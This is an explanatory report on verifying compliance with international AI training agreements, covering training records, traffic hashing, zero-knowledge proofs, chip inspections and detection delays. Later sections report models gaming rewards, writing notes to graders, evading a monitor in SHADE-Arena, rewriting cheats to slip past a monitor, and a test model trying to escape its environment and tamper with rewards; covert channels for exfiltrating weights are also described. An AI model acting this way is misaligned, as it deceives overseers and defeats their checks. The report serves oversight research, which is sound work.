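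The check depends on the recording program, which runs on a computer that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma scrambled the program's code to make it hard to understand or alter. To test this, they asked an AI agent running Kimi K3 to forge a valid record, and it failed after eight hours. They acknowledge that the test was minimal and that the code has not had a full professional audit. An intelligence agency could spend months on the same problem, and if it extracted the signing keys, it could sign any record. The protocol can use a cryptographic proof instead, but Liu and Sharma chose the scrambled program because it is faster.

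### Hashes of network traffic

Equipment outside the developer's computers avoids that weakness. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that would be attached to every cable between a cluster and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The developer would keep the original data and would have to produce the data behind any hash the verifier later asked about.

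Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, gives the developer a copy of everything that goes to the verifier. The developer can compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the developer hasn't altered the hashes on the way.

As with replay, the verifier only needs to check a random sample of the records. If the developer has misreported 0.1% of them, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Hashing the data in smaller pieces takes more storage but makes each challenge less work to answer. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year if it hashed every network packet. One hash a month would take up almost no space, but answering a single challenge would mean repeating a month of work.

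The originals take up more space than the hashes. A cluster of that size answering users' questions at full capacity would need up to 1,260 petabytes of storage a year by the design's estimate, or about €22.5 million in hard drives. This is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and it assumes about 200 bytes per token, which is very wasteful. The device does not exist yet. A software simulation of part of it handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much.

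Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a complete checking procedure based on such hashes. The paper is a working draft, open to corrections, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which two hostile governments each control all the companies in their country.

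In this case, even a trusted cluster may not be achievable. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He therefore proposes placing at least three small computer systems inside the developer's data centre, cut off from all other networks. The developer trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each system receives the same challenged data, repeats the computation and checks it against the rules. The systems release a result only if they all agree.

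Each system also needs fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer give the fast chip the inputs of a computation but not the result the developer claimed, so that a sabotaged chip can't just repeat that result. The simple computer then compares the chip's result with the claimed one.

The procedure distinguishes several kinds of failure. If the developer can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the challenge. If the data match but the computation gives a different result, someone has to find out whether a false declaration or a technical fault was the cause. If the three systems disagree, no result comes out and the disagreement needs investigating. Cankaya leaves open how rival governments would conduct such an investigation, which could be the hardest part in practice.

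Both designs suit the use of models better than their training. A user's question and the model's answer both cross the boundary of the cluster, so the verifier can repeat the computation that produced the answer. During training, most of the relevant traffic stays inside the cluster. A device at the boundary would record the dataset going in and any checkpoints coming out, and a true transcript would have to account for both. To record the gradients as well, the developer would need devices on the much faster internal links. Cankaya expects these devices could record only random samples.

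### Proofs made during training

Cankaya's fallback is to use zero-knowledge proofs instead of a shared checking facility. These proofs let a developer show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. Earlier estimates made this look infeasible for training, with Baker and colleagues citing an overhead of about 500,000 times the original computation. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that developers could avoid most of this overhead by proving only small, randomly chosen parts of a run.

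In their design, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the model's structure and the starting weights before training begins. During the run, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step, and a device like the one described above hashes the traffic between machines. Without this outside record, the developer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never took place, because it makes all the other records itself.

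When the auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips and proves that selected calculations are correct. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, in which each output is the sum of many products. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 4 and 5, and the output is 23. The proof shows that 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23 and that all five numbers match the published hashes, without revealing the numbers. The verifier's machines never handle the developer's data.

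Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of that cost comes from making the arithmetic exactly repeatable, which slowed a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. The estimate does not include producing the proofs. It also does not cover a common way of splitting single layers between chips, where existing repeatable software cuts communication speed by 64% to 89%.

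The timing of the challenge also matters, because the developer would keep the weights from only the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes. For an auditor to check any step after the run, the developer would have to keep the weights from every step or recreate them from checkpoints. Storing the weights from 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The drives would cost about €1.45 million at €500 per 28 terabytes, the price used in the estimate for traffic records. That is affordable for a $100 million run, so a late check seems possible if the parties plan for it.

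Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable prototype could be ready in about three years, and they list 13 problems to solve first. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include several of the largest recent models. So the title's "is possible" refers to a plan for one kind of training, and most of that plan is untested.

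Existing proof systems are much slower. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) compiled figures for them in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. One system proves single steps of a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, each proof took 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per proof, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days, compared with about 40 minutes for the fine-tuning. Proving 299 randomly chosen steps would take 21 hours, so sampling makes today's proofs usable for a small job.

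The proofs are slow partly because they use exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips are built for fast, rounded arithmetic. Existing systems convert the model to whole numbers first, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the rounded arithmetic itself. Memory is another limit. Xia and colleagues could not fit one proof for a 13-billion-weight model on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, but it ran on a GPU with 80.

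A developer can instead prove how well the finished model performs. Xia and colleagues describe a system that does this for a committed model on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long training took. For a 13-billion-weight model, one such proof took 131 seconds to produce, and systems of this kind let the auditor check a proof in under half a second. But such a proof doesn't show which data or methods produced the model.

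### How the methods compare

| Method | Trace kept | Overhead | Largest scale tested | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Hashes of random shards on the chips; shards and transcripts with the developer | Short pauses, plus storage of transcripts; not measured | None | The firmware, the chipmaker and a complete register of chips |
| Witness of every update | Fingerprints of weights and optimizer state, and hashes of data, in one signed record | At most 1.19 times the training time and 1.11 times the memory | 2 billion weights on two GPUs | A scrambled program on the developer's computer |
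| Traffic hashes | Hashes with the verifier; original data with the developer | Storage estimated at under 1% of the data centre's cost | Simulation of one part at 39 megabits per second | Its own recording device, and guards who make sure there is no other way out |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Published hashes of inputs, intermediate values and traffic; recent weights with the developer | Estimated at 2–10% of training cost, without the proofs | Full design untested; existing systems prove single fine-tuning steps at 13 billion weights | The cryptography and the device that records the traffic |

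The witness is the only one of the four that anyone has run from start to finish on a language model, but the verifier has to trust software that the developer controls. Traffic hashes require much less of that trust but provide less information about training. The two would work well together, because a developer who forged a witness would also have to make it consistent with the data that an outside device had recorded entering the cluster.

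### Runs that nobody declared

This evidence helps only with runs that the developer declares. Even a perfect check of a declared run cannot reveal a second cluster that trains a forbidden model, so the verifier also has to account for what all the chips were doing.

Weight snapshots help with this because they don't depend on the developer declaring anything. If an inspected chip holds the hash of a shard from a secret run, the developer has to explain it with a transcript. It can confess, submit a forged transcript or refuse, and Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt. A witness, by contrast, exists only for runs where the developer switched on recording.

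Traffic records can expose a hidden run when its results leave the cluster. The developer would try to hide the results, for example in the timing of packets or in small choices of wording in a model's answers to users. The device described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* releases packets on a fixed schedule to prevent hiding data in their timing. It also overwrites unused or freely chosen fields in each packet with random numbers that both sides helped to generate.

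Wording is harder to control, because a developer can hide information in any small differences the verifier has to tolerate when it repeats the model's answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites an experiment on a 30-billion-weight model in which replay left less than 0.5% of each token's capacity, or about 0.1 bits, for hidden messages, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. But 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could still leak 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable answers would largely prevent this.

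The developer could also fake hardware failures and hide a message in where answers break off. If failures stayed at the normal rate for a cluster of that size, this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Sending a terabyte would take millions of years, but sending a 1,000-word set of instructions, written by a secret model that never leaves the building, would take about 40 days. So traffic records can make it very hard to smuggle out a hidden model, but the developer could still get a short, valuable answer out of it.

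The verifier can also replay samples of the declared work to estimate how much chip time all of it should have taken, then look for chip time that this work doesn't explain. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 chips runs for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days. If each chip averages 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 290,000 chip-days, or 2.9% of the total. To detect it, the verifier's error would have to be smaller than that. The developer could also blame gaps on faults, which are common in honest runs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day.

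Electricity use offers a rougher check on the same accounts. A busy AI chip draws far more power than an idle one, so a meter can show that chips were working when the developer said they were idle. It can't show what they were working on, because a permitted run and a forbidden one may draw the same power. Rapid measurements of the current to the chips might reveal more, because thousands of chips in a large training run compute and then exchange results in step, which makes their current rise and fall together. A developer could blur this pattern with dummy work. A detector that mistook 1% of ordinary jobs for training would also raise ten false alarms a day in a data centre running 1,000 such jobs daily. Such measurements are probably most useful for deciding which chips or hours to examine more closely.

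The verifier could also try to leave no room for a hidden model. Cankaya suggests filling all of a machine's memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine that has kept a secret model in memory must fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, which takes longer (1 to 2 microseconds from another machine, compared with around 0.1 from its own memory). Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would interrupt their work for tens of minutes, so this could only be an occasional test. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has shown that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's by timing responses.

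None of these measurements cover chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Shavit proposes counting chips where they are made, since in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could produce sufficiently advanced ones. An international body would track each chip from the factory to its owner and enter it in a register, and random inspections would confirm that the owner still had it. If chips or their unfinished parts went missing on the way, the last known holder would be responsible. Chips already sold would be harder to register because someone would have to find them first, and Shavit warns that governments may be unable to locate many of them. These untracked chips limit how small a run his system can reliably detect, because a developer could train anything below that size on them.

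## How long detection takes and what a violator gains meanwhile

A violator can use its model before anyone examines the record of the training run. Part of the delay in detection comes from the run itself, which may continue for months after the breach. More time passes while the developer hands over its records and inspectors arrive and check them. If a test fails, the two sides may argue about whether the failure shows a breach or a fault.

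### Where the time goes

Take a developer that trains a trillion-weight model for 100 days and starts using banned data on day 30. After the run, the verifier replays 299 of its 10,000 segments on a trusted cluster a tenth the size of the developer's. The delay might look like this:

| Part of the delay | Assumption | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the run | The breach starts on day 30 of 100 | 70 |
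| Handing over records | 1.2 petabytes of checkpoints over a connection of 10 gigabits per second | 11 |
| Waiting for an inspection | Inspectors come every 28 days, so the average wait is half that | 14 |
| The check itself | Replaying 3% of the run on the smaller cluster | 30 |
| Settling an anomaly | A second replay on other hardware, and time for the developer to explain | 21 |
| Total | | 146 |

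The violator has the finished model for the last 76 of these days.

How long a breach lasts before the run ends depends on the rule. A developer can break a data rule on the first day of a run, but breaks a compute limit only when the run passes it. If a 100-day run uses 10% more compute than the limit allows, the breach starts about nine days before the end.

Spending more money can shorten some of the other parts. A trusted cluster as large as the developer's would cut the check from 30 days to three. If the developer sent checkpoints as it saved them, almost nothing would be left to transfer at the end. Together, these changes would save 38 days.

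The time needed to settle an anomaly is the hardest to predict, and the three weeks in the table are a guess. A harmless fault at OpenAI took much longer to explain. According to a timeline from The Deep Feed (2026), reports of overfamiliar language surfaced inside the company in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the model's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI found the cause in March 2026. A reward meant to reinforce a "Nerdy" personality had given higher scores to answers with metaphors about creatures. Two-thirds of the uses of "goblin" came from the 2.5% of traffic that used this personality, which was the best clue to the cause.

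The explanation took about four months, although OpenAI had all its records and no reason to mislead itself. A developer accused of breaking a treaty could blame a hardware fault, ask for another replay, and then dispute that too. The verifier can't save time by treating every mismatch as a breach, because honest runs sometimes fail a replay.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculated how many chips a verifier has to inspect to find evidence of a forbidden run within a set number of days of its end. In his design, chips save hashes of their weights at random times, and the verifier looks for a hash from a forbidden run. In each monitoring period, it should inspect at least

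s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

chips, where:

- s is the number of chips to inspect per monitoring period;
- p is the chance of detection that the verifier wants;
- H is the compute threshold, in operations;
- a is the number of operations one chip can do per day;
- T is the length of the run in days;
- C is the number of chips the developer owns;
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day;
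- Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days, and also the longest acceptable time between the end of the run and its detection;
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

A developer doing H operations in T days needs H ÷ aT chips, which is a share H ÷ aTC of all its chips. The chance that a chip takes no snapshot during a monitoring period is e^(−fTₘ), so the chance that it takes at least one is 1 − e^(−fTₘ). Multiplying this by the share of chips used gives the probability that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence. The two logarithms convert that probability into the number of chips the verifier has to inspect to find evidence with probability p. Inspections during the run also count, so the verifier can spread them over T ÷ Tₘ periods.

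Suppose a run uses 10% of a developer's chips for 28 days, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching it. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 94% of the chips in the run will have taken at least one by the end. A chip chosen at random from all the developer's chips then has a 9.4% chance of holding evidence, so the verifier has to inspect about 23 chips.

If the verifier wants evidence within seven days of the end of the run, it must inspect chips weekly. Only about half of the chips in the run take a snapshot in any one week, so the total number of chips to inspect over the 28 days rises to about 45. This is an overestimate, because the formula ignores snapshots from earlier weeks, which remain on the chips. With daily snapshots, nearly every chip holds evidence after a week, and the total falls to about 22.

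| Average time between snapshots | Longest delay after the run | Inspections per period | Inspections over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 28 days | 23 | 23 |
| Ten days | 7 days | 11 | 45 |
| One day | 7 days | 5.5 | 22 |

Daily snapshots are still not worthwhile, because they would raise the share of training time lost on a 10,000-chip cluster from about 1.2% to 12%. Inspecting another 23 chips would almost certainly cost less.

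Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that use at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from before the run reaches the threshold is not evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, and a run that ends just above the threshold leaves hardly any incriminating snapshots. His calculation covers the part of the run after the threshold, so if the developer uses the same number of chips throughout, the 28 days in the example are the second half of a 56-day run.

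To catch smaller violations, the verifier can put half the real threshold into the formula. A run that stops at the real threshold after 28 days then has 14 days of incriminating snapshots, and the verifier has to inspect about 22 chips a week instead of 11. Shavit suggests that violations below twice the threshold may not matter much, because a model's error falls only slowly as compute increases, but a state that wants to enforce an exact limit may disagree.

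Frequent inspections can also find a breach before training ends. In the weekly example, each round has a 44% chance of finding evidence, and the chance reaches 82% by the third round, a week before the run ends. A developer who stretches the run over more time needs fewer chips but faces more inspections. Shavit calculates that stretching the run improves the developer's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%.

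The same run takes more inspections to detect if the developer has more chips, because the run uses a smaller share of them. For a run of about 10²⁵ operations, a 30-day limit and a 90% chance of detection, Shavit gives seven inspections a year for a developer with 1,000 chips, 771 for one with 100,000, and 77,200 for one with 10 million.

The last figure matters if a government makes several companies contribute a few chips each to a secret run. To catch such a run, the verifier would have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. Shavit estimated that a hypothetical stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, would require 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

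All these figures cover only the wait for evidence. After an inspector reads a suspicious hash, the developer still has to produce a matching transcript and the verifier has to replay it. Even with a seven-day limit in the formula, the verifier could easily need a month or more to prove a breach.

### What the violator can do in the meantime

A violator can copy the model as soon as training ends, which takes less than half an hour on a fast connection. If copying is the main danger, detecting the violation a day after training instead of three months after achieves very little. To prevent it, the verifier has to stop the run before it ends or control where the weights can go.

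Other gains build up over time, and a model that never leaves the company can still be very useful. Anthropic first gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before publishing the model's *System Card* (2026) on 7 April. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, describes wide internal use in research, model training and security. The model could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, sometimes with little human involvement. Anthropic broke no agreement by training or using it, but a company with a forbidden model could use it in the same ways, and outsiders might not know it existed.

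A violator can also use the model to train others, and the effects of its training can reach successors several generations later. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts written by earlier models, which had learned in a similar way from still older ones. Some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Anthropic describes this as the main indirect pressure it knows of on Mythos Preview's written reasoning.

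Replaying a training run may not reveal that its data came from a forbidden model. Suppose a developer uses a forbidden model to write a billion words of training data, deletes the model, and trains a new one on those data. The new run may replay perfectly because its transcript is accurate, so the verifier has to find out where the data came from to detect the breach. The longer detection takes, the more of these successor models there may be, and the harder it is to decide which of them the agreement should forbid.

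Finally, the developer learns from the run which methods work at full scale, which settings fail, and how much a new technique improves the model. Its researchers will still know this after a verifier has made them delete the weights. If the forbidden model is good at AI research, it can also speed up the developer's permitted work.

### Delays compared with the pace of AI

A 76-day delay after training is long for AI development. Meta took at least 54 days to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, so a violator with enough chips could complete another run of that length before the verifier finished checking the first.

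Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a simple formula for the longest run that makes economic sense:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. If a run takes too long, a competitor can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish with a better model. Chips currently give 1.37 times as much computation per dollar each year, training methods become three times as efficient, and spending on the largest runs grows 3.5-fold. To use these figures in the formula, one takes their natural logarithms, which gives

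T = 1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) = 0.375 years,

or about 4.5 months.

The same figures show how much a violator could gain from a delay. Their product is a 14-fold yearly increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods), which is almost a doubling every three months. A developer that kept up this pace in secret for the 146 days of the earlier example would end with about three times the effective compute it started with. This assumes that it can buy chips and raise money as quickly in secret as companies do openly, which seems unlikely for a small violator but less so for a large state.

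A lead may not last long in an open market. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If a verifier took three months to discover a secret model that matched the best closed ones, anyone might be able to download a model about as good by then. In that case, the violator would have had most of the benefit of its lead, but its model would no longer be exceptionally dangerous.

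An effective agreement would change this, because competitors who keep to a limit don't catch up with a violator. Rahman models a strict agreement in which hardware improves by 6% a year, software by 50%, and spending by 3%. The longest sensible training run then grows from 4.5 months to 740 days (about 24 months). Three months of progress at these rates would add only about 13% to effective compute. But the violator's existing lead would last much longer, so detecting the violation late could be more harmful than in today's market.

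Such long runs give the verifier more time to find them. Rahman expects that the longer a secret operation lasts, the more likely it is to be discovered through whistleblowers, surprise inspections and financial investigations. A violator could finish sooner by using more hardware, but this would mean more sites, more spending and more people who know about the operation. Rahman thinks some violators would still choose long runs, particularly for the most capable models.

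A violator might not need a large data centre. In Rahman's simulations, a developer could do the equivalent of 10²⁵ operations on 34 sites with 16 chips each, connected by ordinary internet links. The chips and other hardware would cost about $31 million. Every site would be below the strictest reporting threshold yet proposed. Inspectors can only select chips that are in the register, so Shavit's formula would not help against such a run if its chips were unregistered.

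### When cheating pays

A developer who cares only about costs and benefits will obey the rule if

p × L > G,

where p is the chance of detection, L is the penalty and G is the expected gain from cheating. The delay doesn't appear in this condition, but it makes G larger.

Suppose a forbidden model is worth $50 million a month to its developer and stays useful for 24 months. The verifier has a 90% chance of finding it, and if it does, the developer loses the model and pays a penalty of $300 million. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 300 = $270 million. If detection comes one month after training, the expected gain is

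G = 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,200 = $165 million.

The first term is the value of one month's use. The second accounts for the 10% chance of keeping the model for all 24 months. Cheating leaves the violator worse off in this case, but better off if detection takes four months.

| Detection after the end of training | Expected gain | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $165 million | $183 million |
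| 3 months | $255 million | $283 million |
| 4 months | $300 million | $333 million |
| 6 months | $390 million | $433 million |
| 12 months | $660 million | $733 million |

The verifier may have to choose between a quick check and a thorough one. With a 90% chance of detection, the $300 million penalty deters a violation as long as the delay is below about 3.3 months. If a more thorough check raises the chance to 99%, the limit rises to nearly 5.8 months. In this example, the verifier can therefore take more than two months longer, provided that the extra time raises the chance of detection that much.

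A developer that has hidden a copy of the model can keep using it after detection, and so gains the full $1.2 billion no matter when the verifier finds out. The penalty would then have to exceed $1.33 billion, and faster detection would not lower that minimum.

A state's gain may be impossible to express in dollars. A government that expects a model to give it a decisive military advantage within three months may not fear a penalty imposed in the fourth, and by then it might be strong enough to refuse the penalty. The verifier would then have to find the breach before the government gains the advantage, because a larger penalty would not deter it.

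### How nuclear inspectors set deadlines

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) defines a warning as early if it comes before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage. Nuclear inspectors have long used numerical deadlines of this kind.

The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium may take only days or weeks, so the traditional goal is to detect a diversion within one month. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel must first go through chemical separation, which takes one to three months, so the goal is three months. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment, so the goal is one year.

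An AI agreement could set deadlines in the same way, by estimating how long a developer needs to turn a breach into a useful model. A model that has just finished pretraining usually needs further training before it is useful for difficult work, which might give the verifier some weeks. A fully trained model is useful as soon as the run ends, so if the agreement is meant to prevent anyone from having one, the deadline has to fall before then.

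The comparison is also imperfect because nobody can predict a model's abilities from its compute or data as well as an inspector can estimate how many bombs a state could make from a few kilograms of missing plutonium. A deadline for detecting AI violations would therefore need a larger safety margin. IAEA inspectors can also find missing material by counting and weighing what remains, but a developer who has copied a model's weights still has the original, so a similar check would not reveal the copy.

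### Choosing when to inspect

A deadline limits the delay, but the verifier must also choose when to inspect. Inspection-game theory, which Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty helped develop for nuclear safeguards, studies this choice. In games about timing, the violator chooses when to cheat to maximize the time before discovery, and the inspector tries to minimize it.

In one simple game, the inspector always comes on 31 December and can make one other visit during the year. Each visit reveals any breach that has already begun. If the violator knows that the other visit will be on 1 July, it can start on 1 January or just after the July visit and have about six months before the breach is detected.

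The inspector can do better with a secret, random date. Let t be the fraction of the year that has passed. The best strategy is to choose the date with probability density 1 ÷ (1 − t), from the start of the year until t = 0.63, which is about 19 August. Later dates in this window are more likely than earlier ones. A violator that starts on 1 January can then expect 4.4 months (0.37 of the year) before discovery. A violator that waits until 19 August also has 4.4 months, because it is discovered at the December visit. Starting between those dates gives the same average, and starting later gives less time.

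Surprise thus cuts the expected delay by about a quarter without adding visits, but it lengthens the worst-case delay. If the random visit comes in early January and the violator starts the next day, the violator has almost a full year before detection. A verifier with a strict deadline therefore can't rely on one random visit. It could instead visit on a random day each month, which keeps some of the surprise and limits the gap between visits to about two months.

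The game assumes that inspectors never miss a breach when they visit. But in the weekly version of Shavit's example, each round of inspections has only a 44% chance of finding evidence, so the verifier needs 2.3 rounds on average. This is another reason to distinguish the frequency of inspections from the time detection takes.

A developer who has committed to its transcript can't alter the evidence before a visit, so visits don't need to be unannounced to protect the evidence. But unpredictable timing still limits how long a violator can benefit. If inspectors come on the first day of every quarter, a violator can plan to finish its run on the second and use the model for almost three months before the next visit.

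### Training faults that developers found late

No international verifier has yet caught a forbidden training run, so no one has measured how long detection takes. The closest evidence comes from developers who found that their own training had broken company policy. Several cases concern models' written reasoning, which both Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep out of the process that assigns rewards.

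| Fault | Release of affected models | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reward code could see the reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026; Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, to selected customers | By 7 April 2026 |
| OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning | GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025; GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March 2026; several others | By 7 May 2026 |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview learned to game its rewards | The company removed three days of training before release | February 2026, during the run |

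The discovery dates in the first two rows are the dates the companies disclosed the faults, which they may have found somewhat earlier. In each case, the fault arose before the first release in the row.

Anthropic's error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes and was limited to computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected the training of Opus 4.6, which had been public for 61 days when Anthropic disclosed the error. Because the company found the error late, the training of Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview was affected too.

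Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a test where models try to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long reasoning, compared with about zero for earlier models. This suggests it has slightly better control over what it writes, but it was also much more capable than those models, so the error may not be the reason.

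OpenAI discovered after training that it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the company built a system that detects such grading automatically and used it to search earlier runs. A news post, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, dates the announcement to 7 May 2026, 63 days after the date on OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and about six months after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found no clear sign that the affected models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, but could not rule out subtler effects.

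Outsiders had not noticed the fault. Redwood Research, in its earlier criticism of Anthropic, had applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward process. Its experts could judge only from OpenAI's public statements and the models' visible behaviour, and neither revealed the fault.

Redwood Research estimates that someone at Anthropic could have noticed the larger error in a few person-hours, and that a reliable process for catching such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. Most of the delay therefore came from nobody looking for the error. Redwood Research also describes an earlier case, with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, in which Anthropic seems to have exposed the reasoning because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so. A verifier with a specific rule to enforce and a schedule for checks might well have been faster in all these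 cases. But a verifier could not count on having the full access these companies had, and unlike them, it might have to find something that was deliberately hidden.

The fault in the last row of the table shows the benefit of checking a run while it is under way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even for tasks that had never mentioned one. It also added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff went back to a checkpoint from before this behaviour, changed the tasks that had caused it, and resumed training. Anthropic lost three days of training, and the fault did not reach a released model.

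Other faults lasted longer. In April 2026, Anthropic paused all changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and graders it trains models on) for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and during the pause it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment concentrated faults that would normally be spread among many sound tasks, so it probably overstates the harm from a few that slip through.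 Even so, an apparently minor error in the training record can lead to serious misbehaviour if it goes unnoticed for long enough.

Automatic monitoring shortened some of these delays, but not all. In tests of a key part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor reinforcement learning, about 90% of sample cheats set off a serious alarm. The company then let Mythos Preview rewrite cheats that the monitor had reliably caught, with up to 50 attempts each and a view of the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of these cheats then fell below the alarm threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard for its own purposes, because it doesn't train models against the monitor. A state that had a copy of the verifier's monitor could practise against it in this way.

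The person who reads an alarm also has to believe it. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false positives, and the company had continued training models on those environments.

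## Why a developer may want the check to come later

A developer that has broken a rule gains from every day of delay, but one that has followed the rules may also want a later check. This is why Harack and colleagues write that late verification could be "a feature, not a bug". Most of an honest developer's reasons concern secrecy, and the rest concern speed.

### Secrets that lose their value

Suppose a developer has found a way to train its models with a third less compute than its rivals need, which makes its training 1.5 times as efficient. If the method leaks during a check on the first day, a rival gains the whole advantage. But training methods become about three times as efficient each year, by the estimate that Rahman uses, so a rival that keeps up with the field will be 1.5 times as efficient as it is now in about 4.4 months. If the check is delayed by 180 days, a leak does much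 less damage, although the rival may still gain something by adding the method to its own improvements.

Arms control experts have also relied on information becoming less sensitive with age. *Step-by-Step Warhead Data Exchange Methodology* (Moon, 2021) proposes that the United States and Russia exchange only historical data on their nuclear warheads, and nothing about current or future positions. Knowing where a warhead was ten years ago helps an attacker much less than knowing where it is today. The two countries had already shared some data of this kind, including data on past warhead shipments, under a cooperation programme that ran from 1992 to 2013.

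This reason applies to both companies and states, but only for secrets that become less sensitive over time. A data centre's location doesn't change, a weakness in a military model matters for as long as the model is in service, and medical details in a company's training data may stay sensitive for a lifetime. To protect secrets like these, the developer needs a check that doesn't expose them at all.

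Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make confidential checks possible for both states and firms. If a trusted cluster releases nothing except "compliant" or "not compliant", it protects a training method as well on day 1 as on day 180. Delaying the check then adds protection only if the cluster leaks. A developer has some reason to want that protection, because Harack and colleagues knew of no existing system that fully combined secrecy with proof of what a computer had done.

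### Rivals who could act on what they learn

States also worry that a disclosure could shift the balance of power. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services worked and that foreign powers would use this to attack his regime. An inspection can also expose a bluff. If a government has let other states believe that its best model matches theirs, and a check shows it is a year behind, those states may make demands they would otherwise have held back.

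According to Harack and colleagues, parties to arms control deals and to peace settlements in civil wars particularly fear sharp shifts of this kind. If the same facts come out piece by piece over two years, the weaker state has time to catch up or find other protection. Companies have less to fear, because a competitor that learns a company's plans can undercut it or hire away its staff but can't attack it.

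### Keeping the check off the training machines

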